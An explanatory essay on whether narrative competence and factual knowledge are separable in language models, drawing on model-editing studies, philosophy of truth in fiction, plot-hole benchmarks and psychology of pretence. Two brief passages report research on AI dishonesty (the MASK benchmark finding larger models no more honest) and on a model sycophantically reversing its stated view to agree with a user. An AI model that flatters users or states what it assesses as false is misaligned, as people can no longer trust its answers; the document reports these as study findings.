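# Whether Storytelling and Factual Knowledge Are Separate Capacities in Language Models

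## The question, with an example

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a large amount of text to continue whatever text a person gives it. The same program can write the next scene of a short story and name the capital of Peru. People judge the scene by whether it fits the story, and the answer about Peru by whether it is correct. The question is whether the program has two capacities or one capacity with two uses. This question has several parts, and a small example illustrates most of them.

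In a short story, the Eiffel Tower stands in Rome, and Anna walks to it. Where is the tower in the story? Which river could Anna cross on her way? Where is the tower really?

In the story, the tower is in Rome, which a reader who had never heard of the Eiffel Tower could learn from the text. The real tower is in Paris, which a person can know without reading the story. The river in the story is the Tiber, but the text never names it, so a reader has to take the city from the story and the river from geography, and assume that this Rome has the same river as the real one. Someone who answered "the Seine" would be remembering the real tower's surroundings but forgetting that the tower is in Rome in the story.

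If a story moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome, how much else moves with it is partly a matter of judgement. *Long-form evaluation of model editing* (2024), which is about changing single facts inside a model, uses the same false sentence about the tower and Rome. Its rating guide accepts as consistent two passages that also put the Champ de Mars, the park at the tower's foot, in Rome. A storyteller could just as easily leave the park in Paris without the tower.

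### One training task for stories and facts

Developers train a language model in stages. *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (Mahowald, Blank and colleagues, 2023) describes pretraining as the stage in which the model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of a word) from the tokens before it. Given a sequence of tokens x₁, …, x_T, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, at place T+1. After "Anna crossed the", for example, "street", "river" and "Tiber" might each get some probability. The training process compares the prediction with the token that actually came next and uses the error to adjust the model's many parameters, also called weights.

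Most of the training text comes from the web, with comparatively small additions such as Wikipedia, according to *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025). *Characterizing Narrative Content in Web-scale LLM Pretraining Data* (Johnson, Ash and colleagues, 2026) measures how story-like the material is. It scores passages from Dolma, an open collection of 3 trillion tokens, on features such as how far events are seen through a character's eyes, how much conflict there is and how firmly the passage places events in time. Books from Project Gutenberg, an online library, scored high on perspective and conflict and lower on time, while Wikipedia had the opposite profile. Nonfiction can also be narrative. Reddit, a discussion site where people often recount their own lives, had a profile similar to Gutenberg's.

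This training rewards a model for predicting the next word, whether or not the sentence is true. After "the tower stands in", the next word is "Rome" in Anna's story and "Paris" in a guidebook, and a model lowers its error by predicting the word that fits each text. Mahowald and colleagues find it unsurprising that models make false statements, since the training objective is a plausible continuation. Still, guidebooks consist largely of true sentences, and a model needs many facts to predict them well.

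Further training then turns the model into an assistant. Fine-tuning is additional training on new data, often for a specific purpose. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people choose which of several outputs they prefer, and training makes the model more likely to produce similar outputs. A model fresh from pretraining might follow "Where is the Eiffel Tower?" with four more quiz questions, because lists of quiz questions are common on the web. After assistant training, it is much more likely to answer directly. The assistant is a default persona, a character whose voice the model writes in. On one view, all of a model's output is this kind of role play.

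### Stored knowledge and context

A trained model can draw on stored knowledge, which is the information held in its weights, and on context, which is the text available to it when it writes the next word. Context includes the story so far, a user's question, and any documents that came with the question.

A model that completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle" has to get the answer from its weights, because the prompt doesn't contain it. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) looked for where in a model such facts are stored. They ran 1,000 factual statements through GPT-2 XL, a small model by present standards, and scrambled its internal encoding of each subject's name, which made the right answer less likely. Then they restored the original internal activity piece by piece to see which pieces brought the answer back. Restoring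 activity in the middle layers, at the last token of the subject's name, had a strong effect. They could make a model place the Space Needle in Paris by slightly changing the weights of one such layer.

There are two ways to make a language model place a Parisian landmark in Rome. A user can give it a story in which the landmark stands there, which changes only the context, or an engineer can edit the model's weights. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) prints text that GPT-2 XL produced after its weights were edited to place the Louvre in Rome, including a passage in which a Pope Hadrian has the museum established there in 1108. The passage reads like fiction, but the model had been given no such story, and a reader could not tell from the passage alone whether the false location came from the context or the weights.

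Both storytelling and factual answers can draw on the context and on the model's weights. The context may hold an encyclopedia article from which a model can copy a true answer. The weights hold patterns of how detective stories usually go, as well as the names of capitals. To name Anna's river, the model uses the city given in the context and recalls the river from its weights.

### Narrative competence and factual knowledge

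Narrative competence is the ability to work out and produce events, motives and details that fit what a story has established. Its standard is truth in the story, meaning what is true in the world the story describes, whether or not it is true in reality. Factual knowledge is the ability to answer questions about the actual world correctly and reliably, however they are worded. Its standard is truth in the world, meaning what is true in reality.

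The words "reliably and across wordings" matter because one right answer is weak evidence. Much research has credited a model with knowing a fact once it fills a single blank correctly. But a model may complete "The capital of Germany is" with Berlin and a longer phrasing of the same sentence with Hamburg, as Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) note in *Defining Knowledge*. They adapt five philosophical definitions of knowledge to language models. One of the strictest requires the model to give a true statement high confidence compared with the alternatives, do the same for everything that follows logically from the statement, and accept nothing that contradicts it. People meet that standard for few facts. Requiring true answers across different wordings is a reasonable compromise, though the 100 philosophers and computer scientists Fierro and colleagues surveyed disagreed about when a model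 can be said to know something.

Fluency is different from both storytelling and factual knowledge. A model can write a graceful paragraph in which Anna sets out on foot but then parks her car at the tower. *Once Upon a Time* (2025), a study of storytelling in small models, cites work from 2019 to 2023 in which models wrote grammatical stories but often failed to keep the facts in them consistent.

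Creativity is another separate quality. If Anna reaches the tower, buys a ticket and takes the lift, the continuation fits the story but is dull. Johnson and colleagues mention a well-documented lack of creativity in machine-written stories, and that criticism can be fair even when a story is fully consistent.

Both abilities use reasoning, which makes it harder to tell which one caused an error. A model that misses the Tiber may lack the fact, or may have it and fail to apply it to Anna's walk. In *FAC2E*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) separated such failures by scoring models on recalling relevant knowledge, on using it and on solving the problem. They found that using the knowledge was a common weakness. *Disentangling Memory and Reasoning Ability in Large Language Models* (2024) makes a similar distinction by labelling each step of an answer as either memory or reasoning.

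A model's honesty depends on whether what it states matches what it assesses as true. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) defines dishonesty as stating something the system "believes" to be false, and incompetence as stating something false that it assesses as true. It adds that dishonesty has no working definition when researchers cannot find out what, if anything, a model assesses as true. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) found that larger models were more accurate on their test but no more honest. A storyteller who puts the tower in Rome is not lying. If a model gave the same sentence in reply to a tourist, it would be a hallucination (a false or unsupported statement presented as fact), or a lie if the model assessed it as false.

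### A nearby distinction that leaves the question open

The best-known way of dividing up language models' abilities, from Mahowald and colleagues, separates formal from functional linguistic competence. Formal competence is command of a language's rules and statistical patterns. It lets a model write "the dogs in my bedroom are asleep" and not "is asleep". Functional competence is the use of language in the world, which relies on abilities that are not specific to language. Mahowald and colleagues discuss four: formal reasoning, world knowledge, social reasoning and situation modelling, which means keeping track of people, objects and events as a text goes on.

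World knowledge and situation modelling thus both count as functional abilities. A clean split between grammar and everything else would leave open whether knowing where the real tower is and tracking where Anna is are separate from each other. Wang and colleagues likewise group factual knowledge and the understanding of narrative structure under "world modeling", with facts filed under remembering and narratives under understanding. Both schemes list the two abilities as separate items, but a model's internal mechanisms need not be divided the same way.

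In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) searched five models for the circuits behind ten small tasks. A task's circuit is the smallest part of the network that can do the task nearly as well as the whole model. Two of the functional tasks resemble simpler versions of the questions about Anna's tower. In one, the model reads which object is in which box and then must name the object in Box F. In the other, it must name Paris as the capital of France.

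They compared circuits in two ways. The first divides the number of connections two circuits share by the number found in either. The median was 0.11 both for pairs of functional tasks and for pairs with one formal and one functional task, so by this measure functional circuits were no more similar to each other than to formal ones. The second runs one task's circuit on a different task, and functional circuits did better on other functional tasks than on formal ones. The same models therefore look divided only by the second measure. Whether storytelling and factual knowledge are separate will likewise depend on what "separate" means.

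### Five senses of "separable"

Two capacities are separable in concept if their definitions allow a person to have either without the other. The questions about Rome and Paris are enough to show that storytelling and factual knowledge meet this test, since a reader can answer either question and fail the other. But the separation has a limit, because a rich story needs details, such as the Tiber, that only someone who knows the facts can supply. None of this establishes yet whether the two capacities are separate in any actual model.

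Separability in learning concerns where the abilities come from. It would be relevant evidence if a model trained on no fiction could still continue Anna's story, or if a model trained only on fiction learned no geography. Johnson and colleagues map the narrative content of training text but do not show how it affects a model. They propose training models on controlled mixtures to find out.

In practice, the question is whether a model can use real facts when asked about the world and the story's details when continuing the story. Halfway through, a user might ask where the tower really is, then return to Anna. A model that answers Paris and then resumes the story in Rome has kept fact and fiction separate on that occasion, regardless of how it works internally.

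Storytelling and factual knowledge are separable in a model's internal representation if different components, or different patterns of activity, carry what is true in the story and what is true in the world. A model may represent a distinction without using it when it writes. *Mary, the Cheeseburger-Eating Vegetarian* (2025) reports that incoherence in a story was detectable in models' internal activity, but the same models did not reliably point it out when asked.

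In the remaining, practical sense, the question is how far anyone can change one ability without changing the other. A single dissociation is a change that harms or improves one ability and leaves the other unchanged. A double dissociation is a pair of such changes, one for each ability. Mahowald and colleagues describe an example in humans, where people with severe aphasia can lose nearly all language but keep their knowledge of the world, while people with semantic dementia still speak but no longer know that pumpkins are typically orange.

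*Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026) reports a single dissociation in language models. Switching off selected internal features linked to narrative impaired story completion and answers to questions about narratives more than switching off random features did, without comparable harm on OpenBookQA, a science quiz. Such a result can mislead if the story tasks are simply easier to disrupt. The opposite dissociation would be a change that ruins answers about the real world in general but leaves Anna's walk intact. Editing a model to place the Space Needle in Paris does not qualify, because it replaces one fact and largely preserves the ability to state others.

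## What a story requires, and how much real-world knowledge it takes

Anna's story doesn't mention the Tiber, but a reader who assumes the river is there is right. Philosophers have debated since the 1970s what makes unstated details like this true in a story. If such details come from the real world, a storyteller who knew no facts could hardly write a scene.

### Two standards for filling the gaps

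Most of the debate starts from the philosopher David Lewis's *Truth in fiction* (1978), which analyzes fiction using possible worlds, which are complete ways that things could have been. In some of these worlds, Anna's story is true and someone tells it as known fact. These worlds differ wildly. In some, Anna has three nostrils, since the author never ruled that out. Lewis therefore counted only the worlds that differ least from a standard of comparison, and he offered two standards.

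The actual world is one source of the facts a story leaves unstated. Among the possible worlds where someone tells the story as known fact, a statement is true in the story if some world where it holds differs less from ours than every world where it fails. Suppose Anna's story is set in a Rome that has the Eiffel Tower, and it mentions a river without naming it. A Rome with the tower and the Tiber differs less from the real city than a Rome with the tower and some other river, so the river is the Tiber, and by the same reasoning Anna has two nostrils.

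The alternative standard is the shared beliefs of the community that produced the story. Lewis compared the candidate worlds with worlds in which those beliefs are true. The philosopher Kendall Walton imagined someone in a society that believes the earth is flat telling a story that ends as a ship sails beyond the horizon. The ship sails safely on by the standard of the actual world, but it is heading for the edge by the standard of the audience's beliefs.

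Walton called the corresponding rules the reality principle and the mutual belief principle. Friend explains in *The Real Foundation of Fictional Worlds* (2017) that both give wrong answers in some cases. The mutual belief principle would make it true in many old novels that slavery is just, even when the plot has nothing to do with slavery. The reality principle implies that a dragon breathes no fire unless its author mentions some, because a world without fire-breathing animals is closer to ours than a world with them. But readers of fantasy rightly expect dragons to breathe fire.

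*Postscripts to "Truth in Fiction"* (Lewis, 1983) uses other stories to explain why a dragon can breathe fire in a story that never says it does. Readers pretend to learn about dragons from one tale after another, much as students of history combine their sources. The dragon breathes fire in the possible worlds closest to ours where everything readers pretend to learn is honest history. On this account, readers fill some of a story's gaps from other fiction rather than from the real world.

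### The real world as a starting point

In 1980 Marie-Laure Ryan, a literary theorist, proposed the principle of minimal departure, which holds that a story's world stays as close to the actual world as possible. Friend shares the intuition but doubts that any single rule can generate everything a story implies. She argues for what she calls the Reality Assumption, that everything true in reality is also true in the story unless the work excludes it.

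The reality principle and Friend's account differ on stories that change a great deal, such as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, in which the earth is a supercomputer built by intelligent mice. Under the reality principle, a reader works out what else would be true if that were so, which could be almost anything, including that human psychology is nothing like ours. On Friend's account, the reader starts with everything that is really true and gives up only what the novel rules out, such as the known history of the planet. The reader keeps ordinary psychology, so the hero's reactions make sense. Anna's reader likewise gives up the tower's location and keeps the rivers. The Reality Assumption doesn't settle every question of interpretation, such as whether the park at the tower's foot also moves to Rome.

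One seemingly odd consequence is that it is true in Voltaire's eighteenth-century *Candide* that the Higgs boson gives particles their mass. Friend accepts this, and so accepts that far more is true in a story than its author or readers could know. She distinguishes what readers must imagine to follow a story from what they would have to accept only if someone raised the question. To follow *Gulliver's Travels*, readers must imagine the voyage to Lilliput, but they need never think about Gulliver's internal organs. A sensible test of narrative competence would therefore cover only the facts that a scene depends on, since no storyteller knows everything that is true in a story.

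### The dependence argument

These theories suggest an argument that storytelling depends on factual knowledge:

1. A story leaves most of what is true in it unstated.
2. Readers and writers fill the gaps from their beliefs about the real world.
3. Narrative competence therefore needs factual knowledge.
4. Factual knowledge does not need narrative competence.

If the argument is sound, someone could lose the ability to tell stories without losing their factual knowledge, but not the other way around.

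Four kinds of story complicate the question of how much real-world knowledge a story takes, each in a different way. The first is the historical novel, such as Hilary Mantel's *Wolf Hall*, which is about the Tudor court. The second is the fairy tale, such as "The Frog Prince", collected by the brothers Grimm. The third is the story that contains a contradiction, such as "Sylvan's Box" (1997) by the logician Graham Priest, in which a man finds a box that is empty and also has something in it. The fourth is the story whose narrator the reader cannot simply trust, such as *Lolita* or *Huckleberry Finn*.

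**Stories leave most things unstated.** This is true of all four. Mantel's characters refer to events that a reader may know nothing about. The Grimms never explain why the princess can't fetch her golden ball from the well herself, or why she runs off after promising to love the frog. Priest doesn't need to explain what a box is for.

With an unreliable narrator, the premise is too weak, because the reader also has to reject some of what the narrator states. Humbert Humbert claims that Lolita is his willing partner, and Huck believes that he sins by helping Jim escape from slavery. Readers conclude that both are wrong. They need to understand people, and right and wrong, to decide which sentences to believe as well as to add what is missing. Lewis discusses a song in which a stockman called Ugly Dave boasts of being the best at everything. Lewis says it is true in the song that Dave is lying,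 but admits that he cannot fully explain why. The singer pretends to be a man who pretends to tell the truth, and Lewis has no analysis of how that differs from pretending to be a man who tells it.

**Readers fill the gaps from beliefs about the real world.** Friend cites experiments that support this. In one by Gernsbacher, Goldsmith and Robertson (1992), people read about Tom, who steals money from the shop where his friend Joe works and later learns that Joe lost his job over it. They then read a sentence about Tom's feelings faster when it mentioned guilt than when it mentioned pride or shyness. In a follow-up without that sentence, people were slower to read a printed word aloud when it did not match the implied emotion, which suggests they had already inferred it while reading the story.

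Weisberg and Goodstein (2009) asked people whether real-world facts that had no bearing on the plot were true in each of three stories. People accepted about three quarters of the mathematical and scientific facts for the realistic story. They accepted mathematical facts at the same rate for the two less realistic stories, but only about half of the scientific ones. They still accepted more than a quarter of the social conventions for the least realistic story, such as that it is rude to pick one's nose.

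Friend takes these results as evidence that readers start from reality. But the readers also used less real-world science than her assumption would suggest, since the plots gave them no reason to drop half of it. "The Frog Prince" has a talking frog, but a reader still needs to know that wells are deep, that frogs can swim and that a princess might not want to live with one. The story is a good reply to critics who think that only a realistic text entitles readers to bring in the real world at all.

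The weakest step in the argument is the inference that narrative competence needs factual knowledge, because the beliefs a story relies on need not be true. Walton's flat-earth audience follows its own story perfectly well with the help of a false belief. False beliefs would cause more trouble in a novel like *Wolf Hall*, because a novelist who had the Tudor succession wrong would soon write a scene that informed readers could not accept. A fairy tale needs a great deal of common sense but hardly any historical facts.

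The step has a second gap. Factual knowledge is an ability to answer questions, but someone who sees that Tom feels guilty has used a truth about people without having to state it. A model could likewise put the right river into Anna's walk and then fail a direct question about the rivers of Rome. The argument shows that storytelling needs information about the world, most of it true, but not that it needs the ability to answer questions with that information. A change that ruined a model's factual answers might therefore leave its stories intact.

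"Sylvan's Box" raises the different difficulty of when to stop applying what one knows. There is no possible world in which the story is fact, so on Lewis's original definition every statement is trivially true in it, including that the box contains the Eiffel Tower. In 1983 Lewis proposed breaking an inconsistent story into consistent fragments and counting as true whatever is true in at least one of them. This works for Conan Doyle's slip about Dr Watson, whose single war wound is in his shoulder in one passage and in his leg in another. It is true in the stories that the wound was in his shoulder and true that it was in his leg, but not true that he was wounded in both.

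The same method makes it true in Priest's story that the box is empty and true that it is not, but never true that it is both, which is what the story is about. Lewis suspected that the hardest cases are deliberately written to defeat such efforts. Friend's approach works better here because she allows that a story can invite readers to imagine two inconsistent things. A reader can give up one law of logic for one box and still assume that boxes have lids and that people find the impossible surprising.

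The premise that **factual knowledge does not need narrative competence** is secure for isolated facts, since naming the capital of Peru takes no skill with stories. It is doubtful for history and testimony, where knowing what happened may take some of the same skills as following a novel. People learn how a war began, or why a company failed, largely from narratives. Friend points out that readers of nonfiction also build a mental model of people, settings and events, and that a firm atheist can report that God exists according to Augustine's *Confessions*. A historian who uses a dishonest memoir has to work out what happened from an unreliable narrator, much as a reader of *Lolita* does.

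### What a plot calls for

The facts of a story so far do not determine what should happen next. Suppose Anna has spent the whole book looking for a brother she lost as a child, and she climbs a tower in Rome. Her brother is one of the least likely people to be at the top, but readers of a certain kind of novel will be disappointed if she finds anyone else, because the genre and the suspense have led them to expect him. A writer who always chose the most likely event would put a stranger there.

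A story can include an improbable meeting without contradicting itself. The brother can be at the top of the tower as long as nothing else in the story rules it out. If he died in the first chapter, his appearance there is a plot hole.

Sometimes a plot needs an event that the story's own facts make unlikely. *Finding Flawed Fictions* (Sclar, Tsvetkov and Ahuja, 2025) lists several examples, two of them taken from Ryan. In *Citizen Kane*, reporters try to discover the meaning of Kane's dying word, although he died alone and nobody could have heard it. In "Little Red Riding Hood", the wolf could eat the girl when he meets her in the forest, but he goes to her grandmother's house and waits for her there, which makes the bedside scene possible.

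Genre affects what is true in a story as well as its plot. Henry James intended *The Turn of the Screw* as a ghost story, but an influential Freudian reading treats it as the account of a deluded narrator. Delusions are more realistic than ghosts, so under the reality principle every reader would have to adopt the Freudian reading, as Friend notes. A reader who knows the genre can instead accept that the ghosts are real in the story.

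People learn the requirements of plot and genre mainly from other stories. A Tudor historian might know every fact behind *Wolf Hall* but be unable to write a chapter of it. The argument that storytelling depends on real-world knowledge therefore applies to only part of the ability to tell stories.

### An early test of models

In *Assessing Language Models' Worldview for Fiction Generation*, Khatun and Brown (2024) started from a version of the dependence argument. They reasoned that an author makes a fictional world by changing a few facts in a stable picture of the real one, so a model without such a picture could not write good fiction. They gave nine models 885 statements, including facts, conspiracy theories, stereotypes and fictional claims, and asked about each in several wordings. They checked whether each model's answers stayed the same across wordings, not whether the answers were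 correct.

Only two of the nine models, GPT-4 Turbo and the much smaller Zephyr, had a fairly consistent picture of the world. Mistral-7B, another small model, denied that computer companies deliberately release faulty programs to sell upgrades. When the user took that denial as given and asked the model to agree, it replied that the user was right and then called the practice common.

Khatun and Brown then asked four models for short stories in which a given statement was true. The stories about fictional claims all had the same outline: unicorns do not exist until someone goes deep into the jungle and finds one. None took place in a world where unicorns were ordinary from the start. Khatun and Brown concluded that the models had no state of the world that they could alter.

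Another explanation is at least as good. The obvious plot for a short story about one surprising claim is the claim's discovery, and the models may have learned too few others. Zephyr gave the most consistent answers about the world but still wrote the same story repeatedly. Consistent answers were evidently not enough for varied fiction, as one would expect if plots must be learned separately. The models date from 2023 or earlier, so the result is mainly of historical interest.

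### Finding plot holes

Sclar and colleagues tested something closer to truth in the story with FlawedFictions, a benchmark in which a model reads a story and decides whether it contains a continuity error. Extending Lewis's theory, they count a statement as an error if the rest of the story, together with whichever of the reader's beliefs carry over into it, implies that the statement is false. The carried-over beliefs matter in cases like *Citizen Kane*, because the film never says that nobody hears the last words of a man who dies alone, and viewers have to supply that belief themselves.

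To make a plot hole, the researchers took an old story from Project Gutenberg and had a language model divide it into three acts and list facts established in the first. They kept the facts that mattered moderately to the rest of the plot. Another model rewrote the whole story with one of these facts reversed. The researchers then joined the original first act to the rewritten second and third acts, so that the later acts contradict the first. A model checked the altered lines, and at least three people judged whether each error that passed was genuine. They accepted 207 of roughly 300 stories. The benchmark also includes an equal number of unaltered stories, for a total of 414, averaging 731 words each.

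Models had to judge whether a story contained an error and point to the sentences that conflicted. The score for locating errors also gives credit for correctly reporting none in an unaltered story. Nine undergraduates studying English did both tasks for a sample of 50 stories. A second set contains longer fairy tales of 1,200 to 4,000 words.

| | Short stories: is there an error? | Short stories: error located | Longer stories: is there an error? | Longer stories: error located |
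|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undergraduates | 0.76 | 0.68 | – | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.35 |
| o1, medium effort | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| GPT-4o, reasoning step by step | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.53 | 0.16 |
| Always answering "no error" | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

The last row is the one to compare with. On short stories, the best model did as well as the students, while several others barely beat a rule that never reports an error. On longer stories, hardly any model beat that rule's score on the locating task. In most cases, more reasoning helped little. When o3-mini's reasoning grew from under 1,000 tokens per story to over 5,000, it located more of the real errors but also reported many more errors in stories that had none, and its score on the locating task fell from 0.52 to 0.47. All of these models date from 2024 or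 early 2025, so the scores are a poor guide to what current systems can do.

Students' mistakes were mostly overlooked details, while models more often flagged errors where there were none. They mistook a character's bluff for an inconsistency, lost count of who was still alive, or treated magic in a fairy tale as a logical error. A model that flags magic as an error is judging the story by what is true in the real world. More factual knowledge would not fix this, because the model already has the relevant fact and fails to set it aside.

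Sclar and colleagues also asked models to summarise fairy tales or retell them in a modern setting, then used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with a second check on its answers, to look for errors. In the summary task, this detector flagged errors in 31% of the original tales and at least 45% of the summaries. In the retelling task, it flagged errors in 14% of the originals and between 27% and 53% of the retellings, depending on the model. These rates come from a fallible detector, not human readers. The summary figures are especially hard to interpret because summaries are shorter than the originals and the detector was less reliable on long texts.

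In one tale, a dragon is in a year-long sleep until his brothers wake him, and he then chases the prince. A model's summary left out the waking, so the dragon chased the prince while still asleep. In some modern retellings, a horse talked to its owner and nobody was surprised. A talking horse was acceptable in the fairy tale, but in the modern setting the real-world rule that horses don't talk applied again, and the models did not adjust for that.

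### Vegetarians and deserts

A model's errors might show whether it relies more on the story or on its knowledge of the world. *Mary, the Cheeseburger-Eating Vegetarian* offers evidence on this from 25 pairs of very short stories, most of them from a psychology experiment. The two stories in each pair share a key sentence. In one pair, Mary orders a cheeseburger in both stories, but in one she has never worried about her diet and in the other she has been a strict vegetarian for ten years.

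The study had six open models rate each story's coherence from 1 to 7. Llama-3.1-70B gave the coherent versions an average of 6.47 and the incoherent ones 4.61. At the other extreme, Qwen2.5-7B hardly distinguished them, with averages of 6.63 and 6.61. Reasoning models were not reliably better and sometimes found fault with harmless details.

Ten of the incoherent stories break an expectation about the setting, for example with a rainstorm in a desert. The other fifteen break a character's established trait, as Mary's story does. Measures of the models' internal activity and of the probability they assigned to the key sentence separated coherent from incoherent versions better when the break involved the setting than when it involved a trait. The study suggests that models may rely more on general knowledge of deserts and restaurants than on what a story has established about a character.

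That would be a notable sign that the two sources are separate, but the evidence is thin. Both kinds of story need both sources, since Mary's order is a contradiction only to someone who knows that cheeseburgers contain meat. The comparison with people is also weak. Readers spent about the same time on the key sentences in both kinds of story, but the original experiment was not designed to compare them, and reading time is an indirect measure of noticing a contradiction.

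The study also tried to separate incoherent events from merely unexpected ones, the distinction that matters for Anna's brother. It used a third version of each story, with an added passage that removes the contradiction. In the added passage for Mary's story, her friend had overheard people talking about a vegetarian and wrongly assumed they meant Mary. A probe (a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activity) distinguished coherent from incoherent versions with at least 80% accuracy in every model. Its best accuracy in distinguishing incoherent from explained versions was 64%, and for the smaller models its accuracy was near or below chance.

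The study takes this as a hint that models respond to surprise more than to contradiction. But if the probes picked up only surprise, they should also have separated the explained stories from the plainly coherent ones, and they were near chance there too. With 25 stories of each kind, the results cannot show whether these models treat a surprising turn differently from a mistake.

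## Believing and imagining in people

A reader of Anna's story imagines that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome but still believes that it is in Paris. Psychologists and philosophers disagree about how the mind does this. Some hold that following a story and judging what is true are different kinds of thinking, while others hold that the same kind of thinking does both and the mind just keeps the results separate. Their evidence comes from children's games, experiments on readers and patients with brain damage.

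### Two modes of thought

The psychologist Bruner (1986), in *Actual Minds, Possible Worlds*, argued that people order their experience in two ways, neither of which can be reduced to the other. In the paradigmatic mode, used in logic and science, they sort things into categories, look for general causes and test claims. In the narrative mode, they think about people's intentions and what becomes of them in a particular time and place. A story has to show both what the characters do and what they know, think and feel. For example, Oedipus sharing Jocasta's bed would make a different story after he learns that she is his mother, even though the action is the same.

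Bruner's case rests on a difference in standards. A good argument convinces people that it is true, while a good story convinces them that it is lifelike. The word "then" also works differently in the two. Given "If x, then y," a reader looks for conditions under which y always follows. Given "The king died, and then the queen died," the same reader looks for a link between these two deaths, such as grief or murder. Unlike novelists, physicists eventually have to predict something that others can test, though they may speculate just as freely.

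All of this could be true of a single ability. A witness and a novelist might use the same skill to describe a street in exactly the same words, even though only the witness would be at fault if the street did not exist. Bruner concedes that both modes may have grown out of "simple exposition", the plain stating of facts. He also accepts that stories normally respect logical consistency and that many scientific hypotheses begin as little stories.

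Bruner's division also differs from the one between narrative competence and factual knowledge. He puts historical accounts in the narrative mode whether or not they are true. The paradigmatic mode is for finding general laws, and particulars matter little in it. "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" is neither a story nor a theory, so it doesn't clearly belong to either mode. Even if Bruner is right that proving a theorem and writing *Madame Bovary* take different kinds of thinking, it is still an open question whether knowing where the tower is and placing it in a story do too.

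### What makes a belief different

In *Doxastic Deliberation* (2005), the philosophers Nishi Shah and David Velleman draw a distinction closer to the one at issue. Someone can believe that the tower is in Rome, assume it for the sake of argument, or imagine it while reading. In each case the person treats the statement as true, which Shah and Velleman call accepting it. These attitudes differ in what makes a person give them up. Someone who believes that the tower is in Rome should change their mind on seeing a photograph of it beside the Seine, but Anna's reader can look at the same photograph and carry on imagining. Shah and Velleman say that belief is regulated for truth, meaning that evidence and reasoning tend to produce, strengthen and remove beliefs.

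Shah and Velleman do not think the regulation is strong, because people believe some things out of wishful thinking. But when people consciously ask themselves whether to believe something, only its truth seems to matter. In Shah and Velleman's example, a president asserts that Iraq is harbouring weapons of mass destruction. A listener who wonders "Should I believe that?" immediately starts to wonder whether Iraq has the weapons. A listener who wonders whether to imagine it need not ask this. Weak regulation cannot explain why the first listener considers only truth, and if regulation were strong enough to explain it, wishful beliefs would not be beliefs.

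Their solution is to add a standard of correctness. To think of an attitude as a belief is to hold that it is correct if and only if it is true, a standard nobody applies to a daydream. People apply this standard only when they think of an attitude as a belief, so wishes can still influence beliefs they form without thinking of them as beliefs.

Other philosophers dispute parts of this account. Papineau (2013), in *There Are No Norms of Belief*, denies that beliefs answer to any special standard beyond general ones such as moral or personal value. Shah and Velleman also hold that imagining something can dispose a person to act much as believing it would, so belief cannot be distinguished by its effect on behaviour. Van Leeuwen, in *The Motivational Role of Belief*, replies that beliefs determine whether and when people act on what they imagine. On this view, a child talks into a banana both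 because he imagines it is a telephone and because he believes he is playing a game. O'Brien, in *Imagination and the Motivational View of Belief*, objects that "behaving as if something were true" is too vague to identify a single role that belief and imagination could share.

Beliefs that people take from stories they know to be invented would be the hardest evidence for Velleman's account to explain, and several experiments described below report such beliefs. But even if his account is right, it supports the idea of two capacities less than it first seems to, because it covers what controls an attitude and doesn't cover what produces it. A single system could work out that Anna has to cross the Tiber and that a tourist has to cross the Seine, and still fit his account, as long as evidence about the real world could revise the conclusion about the tourist without changing the one about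 Anna.

### Pretending that a banana is a telephone

Children start to pretend between 18 and 24 months of age, while they are still learning what ordinary things are. Leslie (1987), in *Pretense and Representation*, asked why pretending does not interfere with this learning. If a child who pretends that a shell is a cup connected shells to her idea of a cup in the same way that she connects real cups to it, her idea of a cup would come to cover shells. Her ideas would become vaguer the more she played, and eventually she could no longer pretend that a shell was a cup, because she would believe it was one. Watching other people pretend would cause the same problem. A child who saw his mother talking into a banana might conclude that bananas are telephones.

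Leslie's answer is a process he calls decoupling. The child's mind copies a representation of the real situation, such as "this is a banana", and puts the copy in something like quotation marks. Someone who reports that John said "the king of France is bald" is not claiming that France has a king. Similarly, the copy is no longer a claim about the world, so the child can change it to "this banana is a telephone". The original stays unchanged and in use, so she still knows that she can eat the banana.

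Reasoning works as usual inside the marks. A child who knows that liquid spills from an upturned cup and wets what it lands on can apply this to pretend tea. She concludes that the table is wet in the game, but she does not fetch a cloth. Under Leslie's rule, a conclusion drawn from a decoupled premise is also decoupled, so he sees no general need for children to learn separate inferences for pretending.

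Much of the criticism of Leslie concerns another part of his theory, the claim that a toddler who pretends has some grasp of pretending as a state of mind. The psychologist Angeline Lillard told children about a troll called Moe, who hops like a kangaroo but does not know what kangaroos are. Most still said that Moe was pretending to be a kangaroo. They seemed to think that pretending is a way of behaving, whatever is in the pretender's mind. Friedman and Leslie (2007) reject accounts that make the young child "a behaviorist about pretense", and cite brain imaging in which adults watching pretend scenes used regions associated with understanding other minds. But adults may well think about pretence differently from toddlers, so the imaging does not settle what children understand. Neither side's position depends on whether pretending uses special rules of inference.

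The philosophers Nichols and Stich developed the idea of shared inference furthest in *A Cognitive Theory of Pretense*. They describe the mind as a set of stores and processes, which they draw as boxes. Two thoughts are in the same box if they have similar causes and effects, so beliefs are in one box and desires in another. They add a Possible World Box, a workspace for representing how things would be under some assumption, even one the person neither believes nor wants to be true. Its contents are in the same code as beliefs, and the same mechanism draws conclusions from both.

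Their theory describes pretence, but they hold that it is also a theory of imagination, and it can be applied to Anna's story step by step:

1. The statement that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome goes into the workspace.
2. The reader's beliefs go in as well, since very little follows from the one statement alone.
3. A process called the UpDater removes or changes whatever conflicts with the new statement, including the belief that the tower is in Paris. The same process revises people's real beliefs when they hear news.
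4. The ordinary inference mechanism draws conclusions from what is left, including that Anna may have to cross the Tiber.

This is close to Friend's Reality Assumption, except that readers here start from what they believe, whether or not it is true.

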